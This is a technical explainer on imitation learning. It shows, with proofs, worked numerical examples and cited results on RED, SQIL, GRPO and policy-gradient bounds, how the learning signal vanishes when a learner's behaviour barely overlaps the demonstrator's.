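# Vanishing learning signal when a learner starts outside the demonstrator's support

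## Learning from demonstrations through a reward

Imitation learning methods use recorded behaviour to train a program to act like a demonstrator, which may be a person, another program or a trained model. Engineers use them when showing a task is easier than defining what counts as doing it well. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists self-driving cars, helicopter flight and game playing among the uses of imitation learning, and treats text generation by language models as another instance of it.

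One way to train a program, called the learner, is to reward it for resembling recorded demonstrations and let it improve by trial and error. This works reasonably well when the learner's early attempts already look a little like the demonstrations. When they look nothing like them, many such rewards are almost the same whatever the learner does, so training stalls at the start.

### A robot arm and twenty reaches

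Suppose a robot arm with seven joints has to reach a cup on a table. An operator steers it to the cup twenty times. Each reach lasts five seconds and a computer logs the arm twenty times a second, so the recordings are twenty runs of a hundred steps each.

Every logged step holds a state and an action. The state is whatever matters for what happens next, here the joint angles, their velocities and the position of the cup. The action is the command sent to the motors. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, assigns a probability to each possible action $a$ in each state $s$. The learner's policy is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called parameters and written $\theta$. A trajectory is one run of a policy from start to finish. If each step earns a numerical reward, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return. The same terms apply to a language model, where the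 state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

A policy's visitation distribution is how often the arm passes through each state, or each pair of state and action, over many runs. In the survey *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call the version over pairs the occupancy measure and note that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A learner that visits each pair as often as the demonstrator does therefore has the demonstrator's policy, so it can imitate the demonstrator by matching this distribution.

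The support of a visitation distribution is the set of states and actions to which it gives non-zero probability. For the operator's reaches, this is roughly a set of smooth paths from the resting pose to the cup. Taken literally, this definition can be too broad, because a policy that adds a little random noise to every command may give some tiny probability to almost anything. The useful measure in practice is overlap, which is how much of the learner's behaviour falls where the demonstrator's behaviour has appreciable probability. An untrained arm that twitches at random has almost no overlap with the operator.

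### Copying actions, or earning a reward

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad ways to turn demonstrations, such as the twenty recordings, into a working policy. Behavioural cloning is supervised learning with the recordings as the labelled dataset. For each of the 2,000 logged states, training raises the probability that the learner gives to the operator's action, and the arm need not move during training. The other way is to derive a reward from the recordings and then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns a high return, through trial and error in the real or simulated environment.

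Cloning is much simpler than learning through a reward. The usual reason for learning a reward anyway is that cloning errors compound. Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the operator visited. Eventually it errs, and the arm ends up in a pose that no recording contains. The policy has no training there, so in the worst case it errs at every remaining step. The first error can occur at any of $T$ steps and can lead to errors at up to $T$ steps, so the worst case is about $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state this bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and note that some problems attain it. With one error per thousand steps and a reach of a hundred steps, the bound allows ten mistakes per reach, while the error rate alone would give 0.1.

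Researchers still dispute how bad this is in practice. Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth comes partly from how earlier work measured the training error. The upper bound on the shortfall grows only in proportion to $T$ if cloning minimises the logarithmic loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded action), the demonstrator is deterministic, and the learner uses the same parameters at every time step. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the cloned policies worse relative to the total available reward.

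Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach a more pessimistic result for machines with continuous commands, such as torques. They construct control problems in which the physics damps every disturbance without correction and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. Even so, any smooth, deterministic learner makes an error in execution that exceeds its error on the demonstrator's own states by a factor exponential in the number of steps. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did much better in their simulations, and cloning is provably safe if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the intended path. The case against cloning is therefore conditional, and it is strongest for continuous control learned from a narrow set of recordings, such as twenty careful reaches by one operator.

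The advantage in these results comes from running the learner in its environment, not from the reward alone. The lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also covers methods that derive a reward from the recordings but never run the learner. A learner that acts and loses reward when it drifts off the path is corrected in the states where a cloned policy has no data. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) find in theory that errors compound less in adversarial imitation, where the reward comes from a classifier trained to tell learner from demonstrator, than in cloning.

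DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, gets corrections without a reward. It runs the learner, asks the demonstrator what to do in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again. If the demonstrator could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the total grows in line with $T$ instead of $T^2$. But DAgger needs a demonstrator that is available during training, because a fixed set of twenty recordings doesn't show what to do in new poses.

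The second reason to derive a reward is that demonstrations often lack actions. A video of a person reaching for a cup shows where the hand went but not the muscle forces, which an electric arm could not use anyway. Actions may not carry over even between two robots. Burnwal and colleagues point out that a slow robot cannot learn to match a fast one by copying its commands. Plain cloning has no usable actions to predict in these cases. A reward can do without them, since it can score the states the learner passes through or the steps from one state to the next. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, even reserve the phrase "learning from demonstrations" for methods that derive a reward from recorded states alone. Cloning is still sometimes possible without recorded actions. A related-work survey in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative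 Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) describes methods that first learn which action leads from one state to the next, then use that model to infer the missing actions.

The drawback of learning through a reward is the trial and error it requires. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Physical AI* that real attempts take time and energy, cause wear, and often need a person to reset the scene. The attempts are worthwhile only if the learner learns something from them.

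### The policy gradient

Most of the methods at issue learn from attempts by following the policy gradient. The recipe is short: let the learner act, see how much each attempt earned, then change the parameters so that the better-paid attempts become likelier. As a formula, with $J(\theta)$ for the expected return of the policy $\pi_\theta$ and $R(\tau)$ for the return of a trajectory $\tau$,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

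The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the probability of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The return $R(\tau)$ sets how far to go in that direction. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over trajectories that the learner produces, so the method is on-policy. In practice, the learner averages over a modest number of sampled trajectories. The oldest algorithm to work this way, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

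The demonstrations enter the formula only through $R(\tau)$, and only at the places the learner visits. A high reward along the operator's paths has no effect on the update until an attempt reaches one of them.

Returns matter relative to one another. Most implementations make this explicit by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the policy's average return, which reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. If five attempts earn 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, their mean is 4, so the weights become −2, −2, −2, −2 and +8, and the update moves the policy firmly towards whatever the arm did in the fifth attempt. If all five earn the same return, whether 2 or 12, every weight is zero. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that when a single sample's return matches the expected return, the action probabilities do not change.

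### When every attempt earns the same

The untrained arm in front of the cup could receive a reward of 1 for each step that matches a recorded pair of state and action, and 0 for any other step. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) consider this kind of reward as a thought experiment in *Random Expert Distillation*. They conclude that it is unlikely to work for continuous actions, because random exploration will hardly ever find the right ones. As a rough estimate, if the recordings keep each of the arm's seven joints within a tenth of its range at some stage of the reach, a pose drawn uniformly at random will match on all seven one time in ten million. At twenty poses a second, that is nearly six days of continuous motion per expected match. Matching velocities and motor commands as well would take even longer.

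Until a hit occurs, every attempt earns 0 and every weight in the update is zero, so the policy doesn't change, and the next batch of attempts looks like the last one and earns 0 too. The reward is flat, meaning that it hardly varies over the behaviour the learner now produces. Its level doesn't matter, so an arm that collects 0.9 at every step for twitching is as stuck as one that collects nothing. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for language models, that the gradient is small when the reward varies little over a model's outputs, even if the average reward is poor.

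A flat reward can still be correct. The 0-or-1 reward, for example, correctly makes the operator's behaviour optimal. While discussing how to infer rewards from demonstrations, Gammelli and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstrator, because it makes all policies equally good. A reward can therefore be right about what the demonstrator did without having a slope where the learner currently is. Much of the design work in imitation goes into being right about the demonstrator.

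The better-known vanishing gradient problem has a similar name but a different cause. In a deep network, gradients can shrink on their way back through the layers because the chain rule multiplies one factor per layer, and a long product of factors below one is tiny. This impedes training on any objective, and changes to the architecture fix it. A flat reward, however, would stall even a policy with a single layer or one stored as a table of probabilities. The derivative of the log-probability need not be small, but its weight is zero, or equal weights make the contributions cancel on average. A quick test to distinguish the two problems is to train the same network on the demonstrations by behavioral cloning. If it learns, the layers are passing gradients well enough.

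The compounding errors of cloning are more closely related to this problem, because there too the learner ends up outside the demonstrator's support. But a cloned policy trains successfully on the recorded paths, starts near them, and drifts away when it is run, whereas the twitching arm starts far away and cannot find them. A team can meet both problems in one project if it switches from cloning to a reward to fix the drift, discards the cloned policy, and starts again from random parameters, only to find that the new reward is flat.

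The remedies change different parts of the training process. Reshaping the reward, for instance by making it fall gradually with distance from the demonstrations, lets a slightly better attempt earn slightly more even far from them. Coupled estimation fits the demonstrator's and the learner's distributions jointly and bases the reward on a comparison of the two, which keeps the learner's current behaviour within the range where the reward is informative. A warm start brings the learner close to the demonstrator before reward-based training begins, either by cloning or by starting from a model that already performs passably. A curriculum orders start states, tasks or tolerances from easy to hard, so the arm might begin a few centimetres from the cup and only later from its resting pose.

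## Why the gradient vanishes without overlap

If every attempt earns the same return, the policy gradient is exactly zero, but most rewards vary between attempts. A reward that falls off smoothly with distance from the demonstrations gives every attempt a slightly different value, even far from them, so the gradient is small but not zero. Its size depends on how much the reward varies across the learner's current behavior.

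### A bound from the spread of the rewards

In a one-decision episode, a learner draws an action $a$ from its policy $\pi_\theta$ and receives a reward $r(a)$. The gradient of the log-probability, $s(a) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$, is called the score. The policy gradient is then the average of reward times score, $\mathbb{E}[r(a)\,s(a)]$.

The score itself averages to zero, because the probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are:

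$$\mathbb{E}[s(a)] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore leaves the gradient as it was. If the constant is the mean reward $\bar r$, then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(a) - \bar r)\, s(a)\big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. The root-mean-square size of $r(a) - \bar r$ is the reward's standard deviation, $\sigma_r$, so

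$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \;\le\; \sigma_r \cdot \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s(a)\|^2}.$$

The second factor measures how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. The reward enters only through $\sigma_r$, so its level has no effect.

Overlap affects the gradient through $\sigma_r$, the standard deviation of the reward. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and is zero outside some region around the demonstrations. If the learner lands in that region with probability $q$, the variance of the reward is at most $q$, so $\sigma_r$ is at most $\sqrt{q}$. For example, if the learner lands there one time in a million, $\sigma_r$ is at most 0.001.

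Under the bound, a small spread in rewards forces a small gradient, but a large spread doesn't guarantee a large one. At the best available policy, the gradient is zero even though rewards may still vary a good deal from draw to draw. Rewards can also vary for reasons outside the learner's control. If the cup is sometimes close to the arm and sometimes far away, returns will differ between episodes even if the arm's actions don't affect them. The relevant spread is therefore the one across the learner's own choices in the same situation.

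### The theorem for language models

For a language model, "the same situation" means the same prompt. The theorem that Razin and colleagues proved is about one prompt $x$ at a time. The model writes an answer of at most $L$ tokens and receives one reward between −1 and 1 for the whole answer. It draws each token from a softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs (logits) into probabilities. Let $V(x;\theta)$ be the expected reward on the prompt, $\sigma_x$ the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers to it, and $B$ the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can move the logits. Then

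$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,B\;\sigma_x^{2/3}.$$

The exponent of 2/3 comes from balancing two terms in the proof. Razin and colleagues split the answers into those whose reward lies within some distance $c$ of the mean and those further out. By Chebyshev's inequality, the further answers have total probability at most $\sigma_x^2/c^2$, so they add at most $4LB\,\sigma_x^2/c^2$ to the gradient. The remaining answers add at most $2LBc$. Setting $c = \sigma_x^{2/3}$ makes both terms proportional to $\sigma_x^{2/3}$, and their sum is the bound.

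Cauchy–Schwarz gives a tighter bound under the same conditions. Each token adds at most $2B$ to the length of the score, so the score of a whole answer has length at most $2LB$, and the gradient is at most $2LB\,\sigma_x$. At a standard deviation of 0.001, this bound is $0.002\,LB$, compared with $0.06\,LB$ for the published one. The exponent of 2/3 in the published bound is best read as a by-product of the proof rather than a description of how fast real gradients shrink.

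Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, does not make up for small gradients on individual prompts. It divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, but that gradient is combined across a batch of prompts. If the reward is flat on half of them, the other half determines the scale, and the flat prompts still contribute almost nothing. Razin and colleagues ran their experiments with Adam, and the flat prompts hardly improved, even in small problems where they could compute the gradient exactly. Switching to PPO, a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, does not help either, because the same bound applies to its gradient at the start of each iteration.

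Razin and colleagues also compare training times in a simplified setting with a linear classifier, exact gradients and very small steps. The reward is 1 for the correct label and −1 for any other. If the model gives the correct label probability $p$, the expected reward is $2p - 1$, and its slope with respect to that label's logit is $2p(1-p)$, which is nearly zero when $p$ is tiny. Supervised training instead raises $\log p$, whose slope is $1 - p$, which is close to one when $p$ is tiny. Let $\sigma_x$ be the standard deviation of the reward on the example at the start of training. Training on the reward takes time at least of order $1/\sigma_x^2$ to classify the example correctly, while supervised training takes at most order $\ln(1/\sigma_x)$. If $p$ starts at one in a million, $\sigma_x$ is about 0.002, and these bounds are about 250,000 and 6, up to constants.

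*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gradient that starts out small can't grow quickly during training, because the higher derivatives of the objective vanish along with it. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the reward variance under the initial model, averaged over the training prompts. This bound holds however accurate the reward model is, so even one that ranks every pair of answers correctly can be arbitrarily slow to learn from if it gives nearly equal rewards to the answers the language model is likely to produce. The paper also proves that the same reward model can be flat for one language model and informative for another, so it makes little sense to call a reward flat without naming the learner.

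### One example in full

Suppose the learner draws a number $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 0.5, and training can change only $m$. The demonstrations sit at 0, and the reward is a bump centred there, $r(x) = \exp(-x^2/(2w^2))$ with $w = 0.5$. Averaging the bump over the learner's distribution gives

$$J(m) = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + 0.5^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(w^2 + 0.5^2)}\right) = 0.707\,e^{-m^2}, \qquad \left|\frac{dJ}{dm}\right| = 1.414\,m\,e^{-m^2}.$$

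| Learner's mean $m$ | Expected reward | Standard deviation of reward | Size of gradient | Samples needed for the error to equal the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.00009 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 840 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 36 million |

The distance appears squared in the exponent, so the decline speeds up as the learner moves away. The gradient shrinks by a factor of a thousand from $m = 1$ to $m = 3$, and by a further factor of five million from $m = 3$ to $m = 5$. The score here is $(x - m)/0.25$, with a root-mean-square size of 2, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is twice the standard deviation of the reward. At $m = 1$ the bound is 0.58, close to the true gradient of 0.52. At $m = 3$ it is 0.0038, about seven times the true gradient.

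With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, the learner needs about 70 updates to get from $m = 2$ to $m = 0.5$. It needs about 3,600 to get from 3 to 2, and about ten billion to get from 5 to 2. A wider bump would provide a usable gradient further out, but with less precision.

At $m = 3$, about one sample in 31,600 lands within 1 of the target. Most of the gradient comes from samples around $x = 1.5$, halfway to the target, where neither the reward nor the learner's probability is negligible. But only about one sample in 740 falls below 1.5.

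### Noise, and what rescaling does to it

The table gives the true gradients, which are averages over infinitely many samples. A learner has to estimate them from a finite batch, which introduces error. At $m = 3$, an estimate from one sample has a standard deviation of about 0.015, which is 29 times the gradient. Averaging over $n$ samples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 840 samples, as listed in the last column, to reduce it to the size of the gradient. Using more samples does not make the gradient itself any larger.

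Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, point out that judging a gradient estimate by its magnitude can be misleading. When the true gradient is tiny, an estimate of zero is very accurate in magnitude but lacks the direction the learner needs.

Rescaling the rewards can lengthen steps that are too short. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for training language models on rewards, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The rescaled rewards have a spread of about one, however small their original differences were.

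In the worked example, this division helps as long as the learner computes the reward exactly. To the right of the target, the sample nearest to zero always gets the highest reward, so even a batch of eight samples gives a step in the right direction, and the division scales that step from negligible to normal size. Adam would have much the same effect, since the example has no other prompts to set the scale.

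But suppose the reward also contains measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. At $m = 3$, the estimate from a batch of eight has an error of about 0.009, or 17 times the true gradient. The batch's standard deviation is now about 0.01, almost all of it from noise. Dividing by it multiplies the noise by about a hundred, so the learner takes full-sized steps in a nearly random direction. Rounding can also destroy the signal. If a constant 0.9 is added to the bump, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can only distinguish rewards about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. That spacing is larger than the reward's standard deviation at $m = 5$.

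Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, describe a case of this kind in language models that recommend films. Several people had answered each request, and one version of the reward was the fraction of them who named a given title. If one list in a group contains a title that one person in forty named, and the other lists score nothing, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that title the same weight as one that all forty named. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. In another, with list length under control, the same reward worked about as well as the one they prefer, and they treat the amplification as a worst case. Their implementation also adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation before dividing. This limits the amplification, but it also means a group whose rewards differ by much less than 0.0001 gives almost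 no learning signal.

For rewards of 0 or 1 there is an exact account, in Bay and Yearick (2026), *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, with $k$ neither 0 nor $G$, the GRPO update for that prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_{+}$ and $\bar s_{-}$ are the average scores of the correct and incorrect answers. Without the division the factor would be $\sigma^2$. As $\sigma$ is never more than one half, dividing makes every update larger, and lopsided groups gain the most. A unanimous group still gives exactly zero. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

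In the worked example, suppose the reward were 1 within a distance of 1 from the target and 0 elsewhere. At $m = 3$, only one group of eight in about 4,000 would contain a hit. The division would triple that group's update and leave the others unchanged. Larger groups do help with prompts that are merely hard. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for a prompt the model solves 5% of the time, it takes a group of 69 to get 95% of the gradient that an unlimited group would give. A group of eight, which is a common size, gives about half.

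### Distances between distributions that do not overlap

Imitation often amounts to minimizing a distance between the learner's visitation distribution and the demonstrator's. Some of these distances are themselves constant when the two distributions don't overlap, so their gradient is zero. In the simplest example, the demonstrator is always at $0$ and the learner is always at $d > 0$.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Here the ratio has a zero in the denominator, so the divergence is infinite for every $d$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each distribution with their equal mixture and averages the two results. The mixture puts probability one half on each point, so each comparison gives $\log(1/\tfrac12) = \log 2$, and so does their average, at any distance. The Wasserstein distance is the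 least work needed to move one distribution onto the other, where work is probability times distance, so here it equals $d$. A learner that could slide its point along the line would get a slope of one from the Wasserstein distance and no usable slope from the other two.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, get the same values for two parallel line segments in a plane. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove more generally that the KL divergence is infinite and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ whenever the two distributions lie on surfaces of lower dimension than the space around them, unless the surfaces align perfectly. This holds even if the surfaces are arbitrarily close together or cross. An operator's smooth reaches are likely to lie on such a surface in the space of joint positions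 and velocities. The Jensen–Shannon result matters for imitation because a standard adversarial classifier estimates this divergence, so the learning signal it provides is also flat.

The conclusion that the KL divergence gives no useful gradient depends on the supports being strictly disjoint. If the learner and demonstrator both have normal distributions with standard deviation 0.5, as in the worked example, the KL divergence becomes $2m^2$. Its slope is $4m$, which grows with distance and reaches 20 at $m = 5$, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence is still within a millionth of $\log 2$. A little noise is therefore enough to give the KL divergence a steep slope. Arjovsky and colleagues note that image models trained by maximum likelihood traditionally rely on added noise for this reason, and that it blurs their pictures. In imitation, the steep slope comes from the far tail of the demonstrator's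 distribution. Twenty recordings provide almost no information about that tail, so whoever fits the density has to assume its shape.

The Wasserstein distance can also be written in terms of a reward, which is the function that best separates the two distributions among those whose slope never exceeds 1. With the demonstrator at 0, one solution is $-|x|$. If the learner in the worked example earns this reward, its gradient has size 1 at both $m = 3$ and $m = 5$. The reward's standard deviation is 0.5 at both distances, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is twice that, so the gradient is as large as the bound allows.

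### Tasks with many steps

When the learner makes many decisions instead of one, its chance of reaching the demonstrator's states can shrink exponentially with the length of the task. Kakade and Langford illustrate this with a row of $n$ states and a goal at the right end. In each state, two of the three actions lead left and one leads right. A policy that picks actions at random needs $3(2^n - n - 1)$ steps on average to reach the goal from the far left. With $n = 50$ that is more than $10^{15}$ steps, or about five million years at the robot arm's twenty steps a second. Until the learner reaches the goal, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

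Unlimited samples wouldn't solve the problem, because even the exact gradient can be tiny. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, study the exact gradient in a similar chain of $H + 2$ states with four actions, where only the far end gives a reward. If the learner gives the correct action a probability below one quarter in every state, the norm of the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. The result as stated covers chains longer than about 560 steps. For $H = 600$, the gradient is below $10^{-71}$, too small for a single-precision number to represent, while the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum on a scale that runs to 601. In still longer chains, many of the higher derivatives are exponentially small too, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions have almost no signal to follow.

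The standard measure of this difficulty is the distribution mismatch coefficient. Let $d^{*}(s)$ be the share of time that an optimal policy spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ each, and let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that a training episode starts in $s$. The coefficient is the largest ratio between them,

$$C = \max_s \frac{d^{*}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

In imitation the optimal policy is the demonstrator's, provided the reward is correct. For policies stored as a table of probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues show that

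$$\text{shortfall from the optimum} \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\; G,$$

where $G$ is the largest improvement that the current gradient promises for a move to any other policy. Kakade and Langford had proved a closely related inequality in 2002. If $C$ is moderate, a small gradient means that the learner is nearly done. If every episode starts at the left end of the chain, $C$ is infinite, because the optimal policy spends time in states where no episode begins. A version of the bound counts the states the learner visits as well as those it starts in, but in the chain of Agarwal and colleagues that ratio is still at least of order $4^H$. A tiny gradient then fits a finished learner and a hopeless one equally well.

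Overlap can also disappear during training. In Kakade and Langford's two-state example, the learner initially spends 20% of its time in the state where it has something important to learn. The gradient pushes the learner towards the other state, because it is there more often and can make quick gains by staying. Its share of time in the important state drops as low as one in ten million, and its average reward plateaus for a long time.

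These results are about following the gradient, and other methods can do better. Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms that seek out rarely visited states solve the chain with a number of samples polynomial in its length. They also show that the natural policy gradient, which rescales the update state by state, comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ updates, regardless of $C$. But this assumes exact gradients, which require knowing exactly how good each action is, even in states the learner almost never reaches. When the learner has to approximate those values, the mismatch multiplies the approximation error in the bound. Like dividing by a batch's standard deviation, rescaling across states cannot supply information that the samples lack.

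Changing where episodes begin can reduce $C$ directly. If training episodes start equally often in each of the fifty states of Kakade and Langford's chain, $C$ is at most 50, and some episodes begin next to the goal. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing start states from prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go. In imitation learning, the demonstrations provide that knowledge because they record the states the demonstrator visited.

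## What common imitation rewards pay far from the demonstrations

A reward derived from demonstrations assigns a number to every state-action pair, most of which the demonstrator never visited. A learner that starts outside the demonstrated states can learn from this reward only if it varies between attempts and is higher for better ones.

### One on the support, zero off it

A support-based reward is high where demonstrations lie and low elsewhere, regardless of how common each behaviour is. The simplest version is 1 inside the demonstrator's support and 0 outside. Wang and colleagues begin with this rule because it works in principle when the actions are discrete and the demonstrator is deterministic. Suppose the learner is in a demonstrated state with four possible actions. It finds the rewarded action after about four tries, and in a predictable environment that action leads to the next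 demonstrated state, where the learner can search again.

With continuous actions, exact matches are too rare for this rule to work, and a motor command that is off by one per cent receives the same 0 as one in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a graded score that gives some reward to actions similar to the demonstrator's.

They also note that a noisy demonstrator's support may be the whole space, so a reward based on a perfect estimate of it would be 1 everywhere and would not guide the learner. They answer that a perfect estimate would need unlimited data, and with unlimited data cloning would work anyway.

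### Random expert distillation

The graded score that Wang and colleagues propose is random expert distillation (RED). It takes four steps:

1. Create a neural network with random weights and freeze it. It turns each pair of state and action into a list of numbers with no particular meaning.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the frozen network's output on the demonstrated pairs.
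3. For any new pair, compute $L$, the squared distance between the two outputs.
4. Pay $r = \exp(-\sigma L)$, where $\sigma$ is a positive constant.

The predictor is trained only on demonstrations, so $L$ is small there and usually larger elsewhere. The justification comes from kernel methods, where a test function exists that is zero exactly on the support, but the neural version has no such guarantee. A predictor could match the frozen network by chance on inputs outside its training data, and a perfect copy of the frozen network would make $L$ zero and the reward 1 everywhere. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary gradient training did not produce a perfect copy.

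The constant $\sigma$ determines how far from the demonstrations the reward remains useful. Wang and colleagues choose it so that the demonstrations mostly get a reward close to 1, so its value depends on the size of the error $L$ on the demonstrations. If that error is typically 0.01 and $\sigma$ is 5, a typical demonstrated pair gets a reward of 0.95. A pair with $L = 2$ gets 0.00005, and one with $L = 3$ gets 0.0000003. The reward is almost flat for a learner whose attempts all lie in this range.

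The slope of the reward with respect to $L$ has size $\sigma e^{-\sigma L}$, which is greatest when $\sigma = 1/L$. For a learner at $L = 2$, the best choice is $\sigma = 0.5$, which makes the slope about 800 times steeper than $\sigma = 5$ does. But with $\sigma = 0.5$, a pair with ten times the demonstrations' typical error still gets a reward of 0.95, so the reward hardly distinguishes a close imitation from a loose one. No single value of $\sigma$ suits both a beginner and a nearly finished learner. Also, nothing in the second step makes $L$ rise steadily with distance from the demonstrations, because the predictor has no training data far from them.

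Wang and colleagues tested RED on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using four demonstrations per task from a program trained by reinforcement learning. They compared it with two methods whose rewards change during training. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) takes its reward from a classifier that keeps training to distinguish the learner from the demonstrator. Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL) uses a similarity function to compare the learner's behaviour with the demonstrations.

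| Task | RED | GAIL | GMMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,626 | 3,614 | 3,309 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,481 | 4,878 | 2,967 |
| Reacher (arm) | −10.4 | −32.4 | −11.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,072 | 4,516 | 3,464 |
| Ant (four legs) | 3,553 | 3,187 | no success |

RED was also much steadier than GAIL on Walker2d, with a standard deviation of 21 against 2,848. But on HalfCheetah and Ant it needed a cloned policy to start from, while GAIL and GMMIL, according to the paper, could start from a random one. For Ant that comparison really rests on GAIL, because Wang and colleagues never got GMMIL to work there. (In a separate driving test with a human demonstrator, they cloned the starting policy for every method.)

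They hypothesise that rewards that evolve may give the learner better incentives to explore. A RED reward that is nearly flat under a random policy would produce the same pattern, and the two explanations are compatible. Episode length may matter too. In Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the body falls, so a reward that is always positive favours staying upright even if it is the same at every step. HalfCheetah episodes always run to full length, so a constant reward does not favour any behaviour. Episode length can't fully explain the pattern, because Ant episodes can also end early.

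The advantage of evolving rewards looks less reliable in a later comparison, *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021), which gave seven methods the same tuning budget on four bodies in another simulator, PyBullet. On HalfCheetah, the demonstrations scored 787 and plain cloning scored 509. RED averaged −1,374. GMMIL scored 226, but GAIL scored only −863, and another adversarial method did as badly as RED.

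### Constant rewards that the learner never has to earn

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives a reward of 1 for every recorded step of the demonstrator and 0 for every step the learner takes itself, even a perfect one. With this reward, the policy gradient would provide no learning signal, because every attempt would earn 0.

SQIL works because it uses a different learning algorithm, soft Q-learning, which fits a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Soft Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn from stored steps no matter who took them. Reddy and colleagues store the demonstrations before training, then draw half of each batch from them and half from the learner's own steps. The learner thus trains on rewarded steps without having to reach them.

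The fitting rule sets the value of a step to its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. High values therefore spread backwards from demonstrated states to the states that lead to them, which gives a learner outside the support a signal to move back towards the demonstrations.

Reddy and colleagues tested imitation methods by starting the learner in situations absent from the demonstrations. In a car-racing game, they turned the car 90 degrees to face the edge of the road. SQIL scored 375, against 480 for the demonstrator, while behavioral cloning (−45) and GAIL (−97) did worse than random driving (−21). In a lunar-landing game with a new starting position, SQIL succeeded in 89% of episodes, GAIL in 67% and cloning in 7%.

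They also removed or changed parts of the method in the landing game. Success fell to 12% without the learner's own steps, and to 41% with the discount factor set to zero, which stops values from spreading between states. It was 47% when a random policy collected the extra steps instead of the learner's own policy. These results support the explanation that values spread backwards through the learner's experience.

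That account also suggests that the method works only if the stored steps connect the learner's states to the demonstrated ones or the network generalises across the gap. The turned car was one tight turn from the road. An arm that twitches at random may never record the steps that join its poses to the operator's path, and then its own data contain only zero rewards.

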